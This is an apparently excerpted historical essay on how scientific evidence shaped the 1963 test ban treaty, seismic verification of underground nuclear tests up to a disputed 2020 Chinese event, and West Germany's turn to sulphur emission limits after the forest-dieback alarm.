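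Scientists soon agreed that fallout reached everyone, but they disagreed about whether small doses did any harm. In 1958 the US Public Health Service reported on milk from five cities. St. Louis had the most strontium-90, but the service said a lifetime of drinking the city's milk would expose a person to only about a quarter of the safe limit. The service was assuming that radiation was harmless below some threshold. As The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) recounts, many physicists rejected that assumption and thought risk rose in proportion to dose, which is now the standard view.

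The expected damage depended heavily on the choice between these models. In November 1954 a commission official told its advisers that the spring's Pacific tests had given the thyroid of every American, about 160 million people, a dose of roughly one rad. In testimony to Congress, Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963) quoted a British estimate of 35 thyroid cancers for every million people exposed to one rad. Without a threshold, that gives 160 × 35 = 5,600 cancers, far too few to stand out among ordinary cases; with a threshold above one rad, it gives none. The inputs are crude and come from different years, but the calculation shows how officials and critics could reach opposite conclusions from similar measurements.

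The chemist Linus Pauling publicly sided with the critics. In January 1958, he presented the United Nations with a petition to end testing, signed by 9,235 scientists. According to the History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing*, he predicted that the tests up to 1958 would eventually produce about a million seriously defective children. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, replied in *Life* magazine that the radiation might even be helpful. By the late 1950s, polls found that most Americans considered fallout a real danger.

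The United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation in 1955, with members from fifteen countries. De Chadarevian explains that this was partly to deflect a demand from India and others for an immediate end to testing. The nuclear powers also rejected a proposal for an independent study and insisted that governments choose the scientists. American and British work made up 53 per cent of the material behind the committee's first report in 1958. In its second report, in 1962, the committee sided more with its non-nuclear members and called for a "final cessation of nuclear tests".

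### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that health agencies around the world collect children's milk teeth. No government took up the idea. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and citizens in St. Louis had founded that spring, started collecting teeth in December. Its members were in a hurry because the children then losing their front teeth had grown them around 1951, before the first hydrogen bombs, and those teeth would give a baseline.

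The committee aimed for 50,000 teeth a year. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries, dentists and drugstores, and each child who sent a tooth received a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". The form recorded the child's birth date, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had spent its first year, and whether it was fed breast milk or formula. Researchers pooled teeth of the same type and birth date, ground them up and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. They also tested bones and teeth from stillborn infants to check that the results from the two tissues agreed. The federal government paid for much of the work, starting with a grant of $197,454. By 1970 the survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth.

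Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the collection, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. The paper covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960 and was mainly about method. Teeth took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio as bone, so researchers could use them to monitor a whole population. The paper also reported that the front teeth of bottle-fed children born in late 1951 had 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, compared with 0.588 for those born in late 1954.

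These numbers measured exposure, not illness. The committee wanted to follow the children's health for ten or fifteen years but never did. In a small study in 2011, the Radiation and Public Health Project, which now owns the leftover teeth, found that donors who had died of cancer by 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as healthy donors. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011), by the project's director, describes the results as not yet conclusive.

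### What Kennedy could have known

The claim that the survey changed President Kennedy's mind usually comes with a statistic that was not yet available when the treaty was signed in August 1963. Reiss's *New York Times* obituary, reproduced in Philosophy of Science Portal's *Deceased--Louise Reiss* (2011), puts the level of strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1963 at fifty times the level for those born in 1950. The figure is plausible, since Rosenthal later reported a peak of 10.6 picocuries for front teeth from late 1963 and early 1964, about 56 times Reiss's figure for late 1951. But children lose their front teeth at about seven, and those born in 1963 were still babies when the treaty was signed. Alvarez and Mangano's account shows when each comparison became available.

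| Children compared | Rise in strontium-90 | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Born in late 1951 and late 1954 | About 3-fold | November 1961 |
| Born in 1951 and 1957 | 7-fold | 1963 |
| Born in 1950 and 1963 | 20- to 80-fold | 1969 |

The Missouri Encyclopedia mentions a 1963 announcement of a thirty-fold rise since 1951. Baby teeth alone could hardly have shown that, because Rosenthal's later figure for children born in 1958, most of whom still had their front teeth in 1963, is only about 18 times Reiss's baseline. The announcement may have relied on stillborn infants or on projections from milk.

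There is better evidence that the results reached the White House. Alvarez and Mangano say the survey's findings went to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with the president. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* repeats a popular story that Kennedy telephoned the Reiss home in 1961, but the story depends on the memory of her son, who was a child at the time. Alvarez and Mangano also quote a recollection that Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen published in 1965. In it, Kennedy learns that rain brings fallout to the ground, then looks out of the window at the rain and says nothing for several minutes. The recollection suggests that fallout troubled him, but it doesn't mention teeth.

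Accounts disagree about when Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, told Congress about the survey. The obituary says June 1963, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held its *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963) hearings. Alvarez and Mangano say August. Eric Reiss was one of eight contributors to the St. Louis committee's statement of 21 August, but its summary is about iodine-131 from the Nevada test site and does not mention teeth. June is therefore the likelier date. The treaty had already been signed by August, so testimony then could affect only the Senate's vote.

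### Why the treaty came in 1963

Kennedy announced the agreement on television on 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators in Moscow initialled the text. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) recalled that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a limited ban with President Eisenhower in 1959 and again with Kennedy in 1961 and 1962. The 1959 proposal came two years before Reiss's paper, and the United States carried out a new series of atmospheric tests in 1962, after the paper was published. Both facts are strong evidence against the idea that the survey persuaded Kennedy to seek a ban.

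The case that fallout in general influenced the treaty is stronger. Test ban talks began in May 1955, fourteen months after the Bravo test, and Adlai Stevenson made the issue part of his 1956 presidential campaign. The American and British position therefore took shape during years of public alarm. This does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted an arrangement in 1963 that it had not accepted before.

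The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious explanation for the treaty other than fallout, but fallout was also getting worse, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. In his speech, Kennedy gave the easing of tension as his first reason for the treaty, and said he had three times had to report that the United States and the Soviet Union were on the verge of direct military confrontation, in Laos, Berlin and Cuba. After a test moratorium ended in 1961, the Soviet Union exploded 31 weapons in 90 days, according to JFK+50's *JFK Announced Nuclear Test Ban Agreement 52 Years Ago Tonight* (2015). In the summer of 1962, officials in Utah took milk off the market because it contained iodine-131. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached its highest monthly level in June 1963, a few weeks before the Moscow talks. These figures mattered mainly for American opinion, though, and Washington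 was already willing to sign.

The negotiators also avoided their oldest dispute, over international inspection, by leaving out underground tests. Kennedy blamed opposition to inspection for the failure of earlier disarmament plans. Other countries could detect tests in the air or under water from a distance, but it was hard to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty therefore needed, in Kennedy's words, "no control posts, no onsite inspection, no international body".

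It is hard to say whether fallout or ease of detection did more to determine which tests the treaty bans. Both are reasons to ban atmospheric tests, because the debris that contaminates milk also makes a test detectable. One clause does seem to be aimed at fallout, since it forbids even an underground explosion if its radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that sets it off. The ban on tests in space fits neither reason well, since Kennedy admitted that tests millions of miles away might go undetected, and such tests would not contaminate milk.

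Fallout was the second of Kennedy's four reasons for the treaty. He conceded that the number of cancers "might seem statistically small to some" compared with natural hazards, but argued that even one death or one malformed baby should matter. His third reason was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and his fourth was that unlimited testing would leave both sides less secure. He added that the United States had chosen smaller, more efficient warheads over very large ones and could go on testing underground. In the joining condition, C was low and r was high, so a modest estimate of the damage was enough to justify joining. A speech meant to win over voters and senators doesn't prove Kennedy's private motives, but the same reasoning explains why the offer had survived a change of president.

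De Chadarevian argues that the 1962 UN report helped set the stage but that the tooth survey did more to sway American opinion and the Kennedy administration, especially once women's groups had taken up the issue. The Women Strike for Peace protest she cites took place on 1 November 1961, three weeks before Reiss's paper appeared, so it is better evidence of general alarm about fallout than of the survey's influence. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that activism and the survey also contributed to Eisenhower's suspension of tests in the late 1950s, but the survey had published nothing by then.

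Its influence on the Senate is easier to believe. Barry Commoner, a biologist and a founder of the St. Louis committee, recalled that senators received a flood of letters from parents and were impressed by how much the parents knew about strontium-90, though he was judging his own campaign. Opponents argued that a ban would endanger national security, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting. The vote was 80 to 19, according to The Raab Collection, a dealer in historical documents. The treaty would have failed only if at least 15 of its supporters had voted against it, so the letters were decisive only if they won over at least that many senators.

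### What the ban changed

The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not test in the atmosphere again. Counts of the earlier tests vary a little, but the History News Network gives 434 American and Soviet atmospheric explosions up to 1963, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health counts 215 American ones. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk averaged 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 and had fallen to about 9 by 1967. Children born in 1968 had half as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1963.

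More than a hundred states joined the treaty, but France and China did not, and they carried out nearly 70 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. Rosenthal noticed that the strontium-90 level in St. Louis milk stopped falling after 1967, and concluded that new strontium-90 was arriving fast enough to offset the decay of the old. The French and Chinese tests are a likely source.

France had sat on the UN radiation committee from the start, so it had the evidence, but it had more to lose by giving up atmospheric tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs in the 1950s and could refine their designs underground. France and China had yet to build one, and both first tested theirs in the air, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Kennedy had also presented the treaty as a way to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which gave governments that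 wanted them another reason to refuse.

The superpowers moved their tests underground. During the Cold War they exploded about 1,300 weapons there, about three times as many as in the air, and most of these underground tests took place after 1963. In their August 1963 testimony, Blumenthal and colleagues listed at least seven underground tests that had leaked radioactive clouds, including one near Carlsbad, New Mexico.

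But by then the main source of public alarm was disappearing. The St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution, and federal money for the tooth survey ran out in 1970. Alvarez and Mangano believe the survey hastened the treaty but acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up.

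## Seismic detection and the failure to ban underground nuclear tests

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the superpowers could move their testing underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, and their leaders apparently wanted one. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how American estimates of what seismologists could detect fell within months of the first technical agreement. Much of that pessimism later proved wrong, but at the time the new evidence lowered r in the joining condition, the share of the damage a treaty averts, because a ban that one side can break in secret protects the other less.

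### Earthquakes, explosions and magnitude

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. The fastest, the P-wave, travels through the deep interior much as sound travels through air. Seismologists locate its source by comparing its arrival times at several stations. Surface waves are slower and spread along the ground.

In 1958 seismologists had one accepted way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. An earthquake pushes some of the surrounding rock and pulls the rest, so the ground at some stations should move down first. In practice the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

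Research in the 1960s produced a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Shallow earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with P-waves of the same size. In data from Nevada, they were on average more than six times stronger. Seismologists can also rule out most earthquakes as possible tests by their location, since nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down.

Magnitude describes the size of the recorded waves on a logarithmic scale, so each whole step means waves ten times larger. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The fit depends on the rock around the bomb and along the waves' path, so the same magnitude can correspond to very different yields. Richards and Zavales give three such formulas.

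| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | Nevada, as American experts believed in 1960 | About 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, as published in 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | The main Soviet test site, as published in 1992 | About 2.5 kilotons |

### The Geneva conference of 1958

Scientists from eight countries began meeting in Geneva on 1 July 1958, as the Conference of Experts, to work out whether compliance with a test ban could be verified. The Soviet government thought the meeting was a formality before a treaty, while the American government thought it would show whether a treaty was feasible. The delegates had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier.

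The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, relying on existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, the posts would be between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart.

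Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining suspicious events, which the conference estimated at 20 to 100 a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* calculated that one side or the other would therefore suspect a violation two to eight times a month. Each inspection would mean searching 40 to 80 square miles. The Western delegates wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The conference did not settle this dispute, but both sides endorsed a network based on Penney's. The next day Eisenhower proposed treaty talks from 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year.

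### Hardtack II and the big hole

The United States ran one more test series, Hardtack II, before the talks began. Two of its eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave useful seismic data. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a secret meeting on 30 December 1958 about the results. The signals were about 60 per cent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first movement was harder to read. A panel of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' claims about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

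James Fisk, who had led the American delegation at the conference, told the meeting that the network could still detect explosions about as well as before. The main change was that it would identify fewer of them, so many more earthquakes would look suspicious. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, later told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

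The weaker signals explain only a small part of that increase. A signal 40 per cent weaker lowers the magnitude by about 0.2, which alone would raise the number of comparable earthquakes by about half, judging by Soviet earthquake counts that American officials presented in 1962. Most of the increase must have come from Romney's other assumptions, several of which Richards and Zavales find badly wrong. He counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while seismologists now count about 7,500, and he underestimated the network. By the early 1970s it was clear that the Soviet Union and China had approximately zero such ambiguous earthquakes.

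The White House asked a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner how to restore the network's performance. In January 1959, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel suggested 100 seismometers per post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. It also suggested studying surface waves, which it thought could identify at least a quarter of earthquakes in the disputed range and perhaps many more. The panel proposed this method within weeks of the bad news, and it later solved much of the problem, but at the time nobody had tested it on enough explosions.

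Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had worked out how a state might secretly break a test ban. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this method, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Berkner's panel considered the theory in March and thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely, which would make a 50-kiloton test look like 5 kilotons.

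Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, helped present in Geneva the theory that setting off a bomb in a cavity would weaken its seismic signal. He recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They conceded that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Chemical explosions in cavities soon confirmed the effect, though by a factor of less than 300, and later American tests of small nuclear devices in cavities cut the signal by a factor of about 70. One American project budgeted a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

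### The retreat to a partial ban

The Atomic Energy Commission saw the Hardtack II data as a reason to ban only tests that outsiders could detect and identify, starting with those in the atmosphere. The commission ran the weapons programme, so the recommendation suited its interests. The president's science advisers warned in a paper that such a ban would address public fears of fallout but probably have little effect on weapons development.

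Eisenhower's change of position is better evidence that the findings mattered, because he wanted a full ban. In April 1959 he proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, and Khrushchev refused. In February 1960 the United States offered to extend the ban to underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and did not propose a number of inspections.

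Both governments were negotiating with an inaccurate conversion from seismic magnitude to explosive yield. American experts thought the magnitude limit allowed tests of about 20 kilotons, but it would have allowed only about 2.5 at the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing. The Soviet Union had in effect accepted a limit about four times tighter for itself than for the United States. In 1960 Soviet scientists reported that a chemical explosion in Kirgizia had produced unusually strong seismic waves, an early hint of this difference, but Latter did not believe them.

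### Eight inspections or three

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva talks collapsed the following January. By then new evidence was starting to strengthen the case for a ban. Project Vela, the research programme that followed Berkner's report, found that earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes were too high, and the estimated number above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40. In 1962 the United States dropped the magnitude limit. After the Cuban missile crisis it reduced the number of annual inspections it demanded from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev offered only two or three.

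American officials then expected about 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75. If there were 15, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test site, three inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of finding the test and eight would have a 53 per cent chance. If five of the 15 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 74 per cent with three inspections and nearly 100 per cent with eight. A weapons programme usually needs a series of tests, so three inspections had some deterrent value, though they would not have helped detect tests muffled below magnitude 4.75.

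Neither side compromised further on inspections. Soviet leaders believed that the West would use them for spying. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and some of the newer evidence helped his opponents. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres, but it was actually about 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the explosion would have been classed as an earthquake. In March 1963 the seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, could weaken its seismic signal 200-fold.

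Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have approved a full ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number. The American military was unwilling to give up underground testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a large underground programme a condition of supporting even the partial treaty. Doubts about detection were one of several obstacles, though they gave opponents a technical reason to refuse.

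By the late 1960s seismologists could distinguish nearly all earthquakes from explosions down to magnitude 4.5, a capability the United States had wanted in 1963. They relied on a new worldwide network of about 125 stations, built on the Berkner panel's advice. Governments did not use the improvement to revive the proposed ban, because better detection did not outweigh the value that each side placed on testing. They carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963 and, apart from brief talks in the late 1970s, did not negotiate seriously again until 1994.

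### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined, and his officials argued that nobody could verify a halt. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how scientists outside the American government set out to show that verification was possible. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to run seismic stations around both countries' test sites.

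American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and set up three stations around the main Soviet test site. They chose instruments that record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because distant earthquakes mask small explosions less at those frequencies. The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carries seismic waves, data that had been missing in 1960.

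In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in the project that placed foreign monitoring stations on Soviet territory, say that this openness had a dramatic effect on the House. Soviet governments had resisted such monitoring since the 1950s, so the stations provided evidence about whether the Soviet Union would allow access, as well as about seismology. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The law that George H. W. Bush signed that October also required negotiations on a complete ban.

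### The 1996 treaty and the Senate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere. Its monitoring network has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the design negotiators discussed in 1960, along with instruments that detect sound in air and water and sample for radioactive particles. Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously and can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, a far lower threshold than anyone expected of the Geneva network. KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, reports that 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified.

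On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed 67 votes. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small or muffled tests, and that the United States could not be sure its ageing warheads would work without testing them. The directors of the weapons laboratories would not guarantee that computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments could replace testing. Party politics also played a part. Republican leaders allowed only a few days for hearings and debate, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a delay.

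The objection about small tests was hard to answer with better instruments. In 1960 negotiators had discussed banning underground tests above a set magnitude, so they could ask whether a network was sensitive enough to detect those tests. The 1996 treaty has no lower limit and prohibits every nuclear test explosion, whatever the yield, as a group of advisers to the CTBTO, which runs the network, confirmed in a statement (CTBTO, 2019). No network can detect explosions down to zero yield, so a senator who demanded certainty would always have a reason to vote against the treaty.

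The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, examined the disputed points in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). It concluded that monitors could identify explosions of one kiloton anywhere unless a state took special steps to hide them, and that a state could not confidently hide even a muffled test above one or two kilotons. It also concluded that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing if it funded the work. A second study in 2012 found that both monitoring and warhead maintenance had improved. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so it is unclear whether the studies would change the result.

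According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 have ratified it, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. Those nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In late October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear whether Trump meant explosive tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

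In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from the site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. He said China had muffled it in an underground chamber. China called the claim unfounded and accused Washington of seeking an excuse to resume testing.

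The Kazakh station belongs to the treaty's own network, so the two sides were interpreting some of the same data. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, replied in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart. He said both events were far smaller than an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest the network can reliably identify, and that this data alone could not establish their cause. That limit is a tenth of the 5 kilotons that the experts aimed for in 1958. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

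For a magnitude of 2.75, the formulas for Nevada and Kazakhstan would give yields of about 36 and 5 tonnes respectively, if the bomb was not muffled. Seismologists fitted the formulas to much larger explosions, so these figures are rough. With the tenfold muffling that Berkner's panel expected, the device could have had ten times the yield and still been under the network's limit. The treaty would prohibit a test of any of these sizes. Von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence ambiguous. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network, a test that its analysts missed, or no test at all.

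On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). The explosion imitated the kind of muffled test that Washington accuses China of conducting (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In mid-November Russia's envoy in Vienna warned that Moscow would respond if the United States resumed nuclear testing (Report, *В РФ заявили, что ответят на возобновление ядерных испытаний США*, 2026).

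Inspectors on the ground might find evidence that seismometers cannot provide. But Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the organisation can send them only once the treaty is in force. Meanwhile, Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the United States is open to including test sites.

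## Dying forests and West Germany's turn to sulphur limits

In 1979 West Germany and Britain, the largest sources of sulphur pollution in Western Europe, made sure that a new treaty on air pollution set no binding limits. German scientists then warned that acid from the air was killing the country's forests. Their warning helped to reverse the government's position, and by 1983 West Germany was imposing strict limits on its own power stations and asking other governments to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Much of what the scientists predicted did not happen.

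### How one country's sulphur falls on another

Coal and heavy oil contain sulphur, which burns to form the gas sulphur dioxide (SO₂). Over the following hours and days, the gas reacts with oxygen and water in the air to form sulphuric acid:

2 SO₂ + O₂ → 2 SO₃

SO₃ + H₂O → H₂SO₄

Rain and snow bring the acid down, and some of the sulphur settles as gas or dust. Where the soil contains few minerals that neutralise acid, as in much of Scandinavia, the acid passes into lakes and rivers. It also dissolves aluminium from the soil, and the aluminium poisons fish and can damage tree roots. For decades the usual way to reduce air pollution near a power station was to build a taller chimney, which spread the same sulphur over a larger area.

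The Scottish chemist Robert Angus Smith described the acid rain of Manchester in 1852, and Eville Gorham and colleagues worked out many of its effects on lakes and soils between 1955 and 1963. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) says that almost nobody took notice of either. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén drew more attention with a newspaper article that accused the nations of Europe of "chemical warfare". Rain and surface water had become much more acid over the previous decade, and he blamed Europe's growing sulphur emissions. He drew on measurements of rain from across Europe, which existed because Swedish researchers had wanted to know how much fertiliser crops received from the air.

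Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial states. Delegates to its air pollution committee thought SO₂ was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. They changed their minds when the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had travelled between continents.

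Eleven countries then joined an OECD project to measure how sulphur moved between countries. Researchers counted each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used a model of the atmosphere to connect the two. They could then draw up "blame matrices", tables that show how much of each country's pollution lands on each of the others. In 1977 they concluded that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every European country. *Ten billion dying trees*, a newspaper article from April 1982, reported that about 250,000 tons of sulphur fell on Norway each year and that 60,000 tons of it, or 24 per cent, came from Britain.

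### The convention of 1979

The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, signed in November 1979, included both Western and communist states. The Nordic countries had wanted a 30 per cent cut in SO₂ emissions, but West Germany and Britain resisted any specific figure. The parties therefore promised only to "endeavour" to reduce pollution "as far as possible", using the best technology that was economically feasible. The convention also took over a monitoring programme, EMEP, that kept the blame matrices up to date. *A chronology of global air quality* explains that the measurements had to run for many years because the weather varies so much from year to year.

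Sprinz and Wahl, in *Reversing Course*, attribute West Germany's resistance to its belief that its own ecosystems were suffering little damage. The government also wanted to burn more domestic coal after the oil shock of the 1970s. In 1975 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt met industrialists and trade union leaders, who agreed to put the economy before the environment, and the government proposed no new environmental laws until 1978.

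In 1978 a government report told the West German parliament that tall chimneys might be carrying SO₂ to distant forests and harming them. The interior ministry, which was responsible for the environment, had already planned stricter emission limits. But *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (von Detten 2010) describes how the power industry, backed by the economics ministry and the chancellor's office, defeated the interior ministry's proposed limits for large power plants. The OECD results had shown that German sulphur was reaching Scandinavia. In the joining condition, this raised p, the probability that the harm was real, but did little to raise D, the damage to West Germany, because the dead fish were in Norway.

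### Ulrich's hypothesis and the alarm of 1981

Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had spent years studying what entered and left the forest soil in the Solling hills. In 1979 he and his colleagues published results that suggested a strong link between SO₂ emissions and dying trees. Ulrich proposed that acid deposition had changed the soil's chemistry and released aluminium, which is toxic to roots. Foresters had long known that smoke killed trees close to smelters and power stations. Ulrich's mechanism could also explain the sick trees that foresters were reporting in hills far from any factory.

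At a hearing held by the agriculture ministry in the summer of 1981, scientists warned of forest damage over large areas. The ministry had been passive about emission limits, but afterwards it became one of their main supporters. Public alarm followed that November with a three-part series in the news magazine Der Spiegel. In the magazine's *The Forest is Dying* (1981), Ulrich said that the first great forests would die within five years and "can no longer be saved".

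People thought they could check for themselves whether the forests were dying, because the main symptom was a thin crown. Surveyors learned that if they could see the sky while standing under a spruce, something was probably wrong, and popular magazines printed pictures much like the ones used to train them. In autumn 1982 the federal and state governments reported that 7.7 per cent of the forest area was damaged. Later surveys classed 10 per cent as at least moderately ill in 1983 and 17 per cent in 1984. The apparent rapid spread is uncertain because, as von Detten points out, no comparable data exist from before 1984. Nobody knows how thin the crowns had been in earlier decades.

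### From Stockholm to Helsinki

By spring 1982 officials had a new draft of the power plant rules. That June, at a ministerial conference on acid rain in Stockholm, West Germany sided with the Nordic countries. Helmut Kohl's conservative-led coalition replaced Schmidt's government in October and kept the policy. In 1983 it issued the Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants, which applied to existing plants as well as new ones. Operators could comply by fitting equipment to remove sulphur from the waste gas before it reached the chimney, a technique a German plant had first used in 1971.

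With its own law in place, the government pressed for a treaty. In June 1983 it supported a renewed Nordic proposal for a 30 per cent cut, and in March 1984 it joined the "30% Club", whose members, including Canada and France, promised to make that cut between 1980 and 1993. Many Eastern European states promised much the same at a conference in Munich later that year.

The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 made the promise binding. A state could reduce either its emissions or their "transboundary fluxes" by 30 per cent, according to the protocol's full title in the collection of texts from UNECE, the United Nations commission that administers the convention. A country as large as the Soviet Union could therefore comply by cutting only the pollution that crossed its borders.

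West German chimneys released about 3.5 million tonnes of SO₂ a year in the early 1980s, according to a contemporary account published by GHDI, an archive of German historical documents. By 1986 emissions had fallen by more than 30 per cent from their 1980 level, seven years before the protocol's deadline. Sprinz and Wahl conclude that domestic rules achieved this cut and that the protocol required little more. By 1985 joining cost West Germany almost nothing extra, because it had already decided to pay for the cuts.

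### Why the government changed its mind

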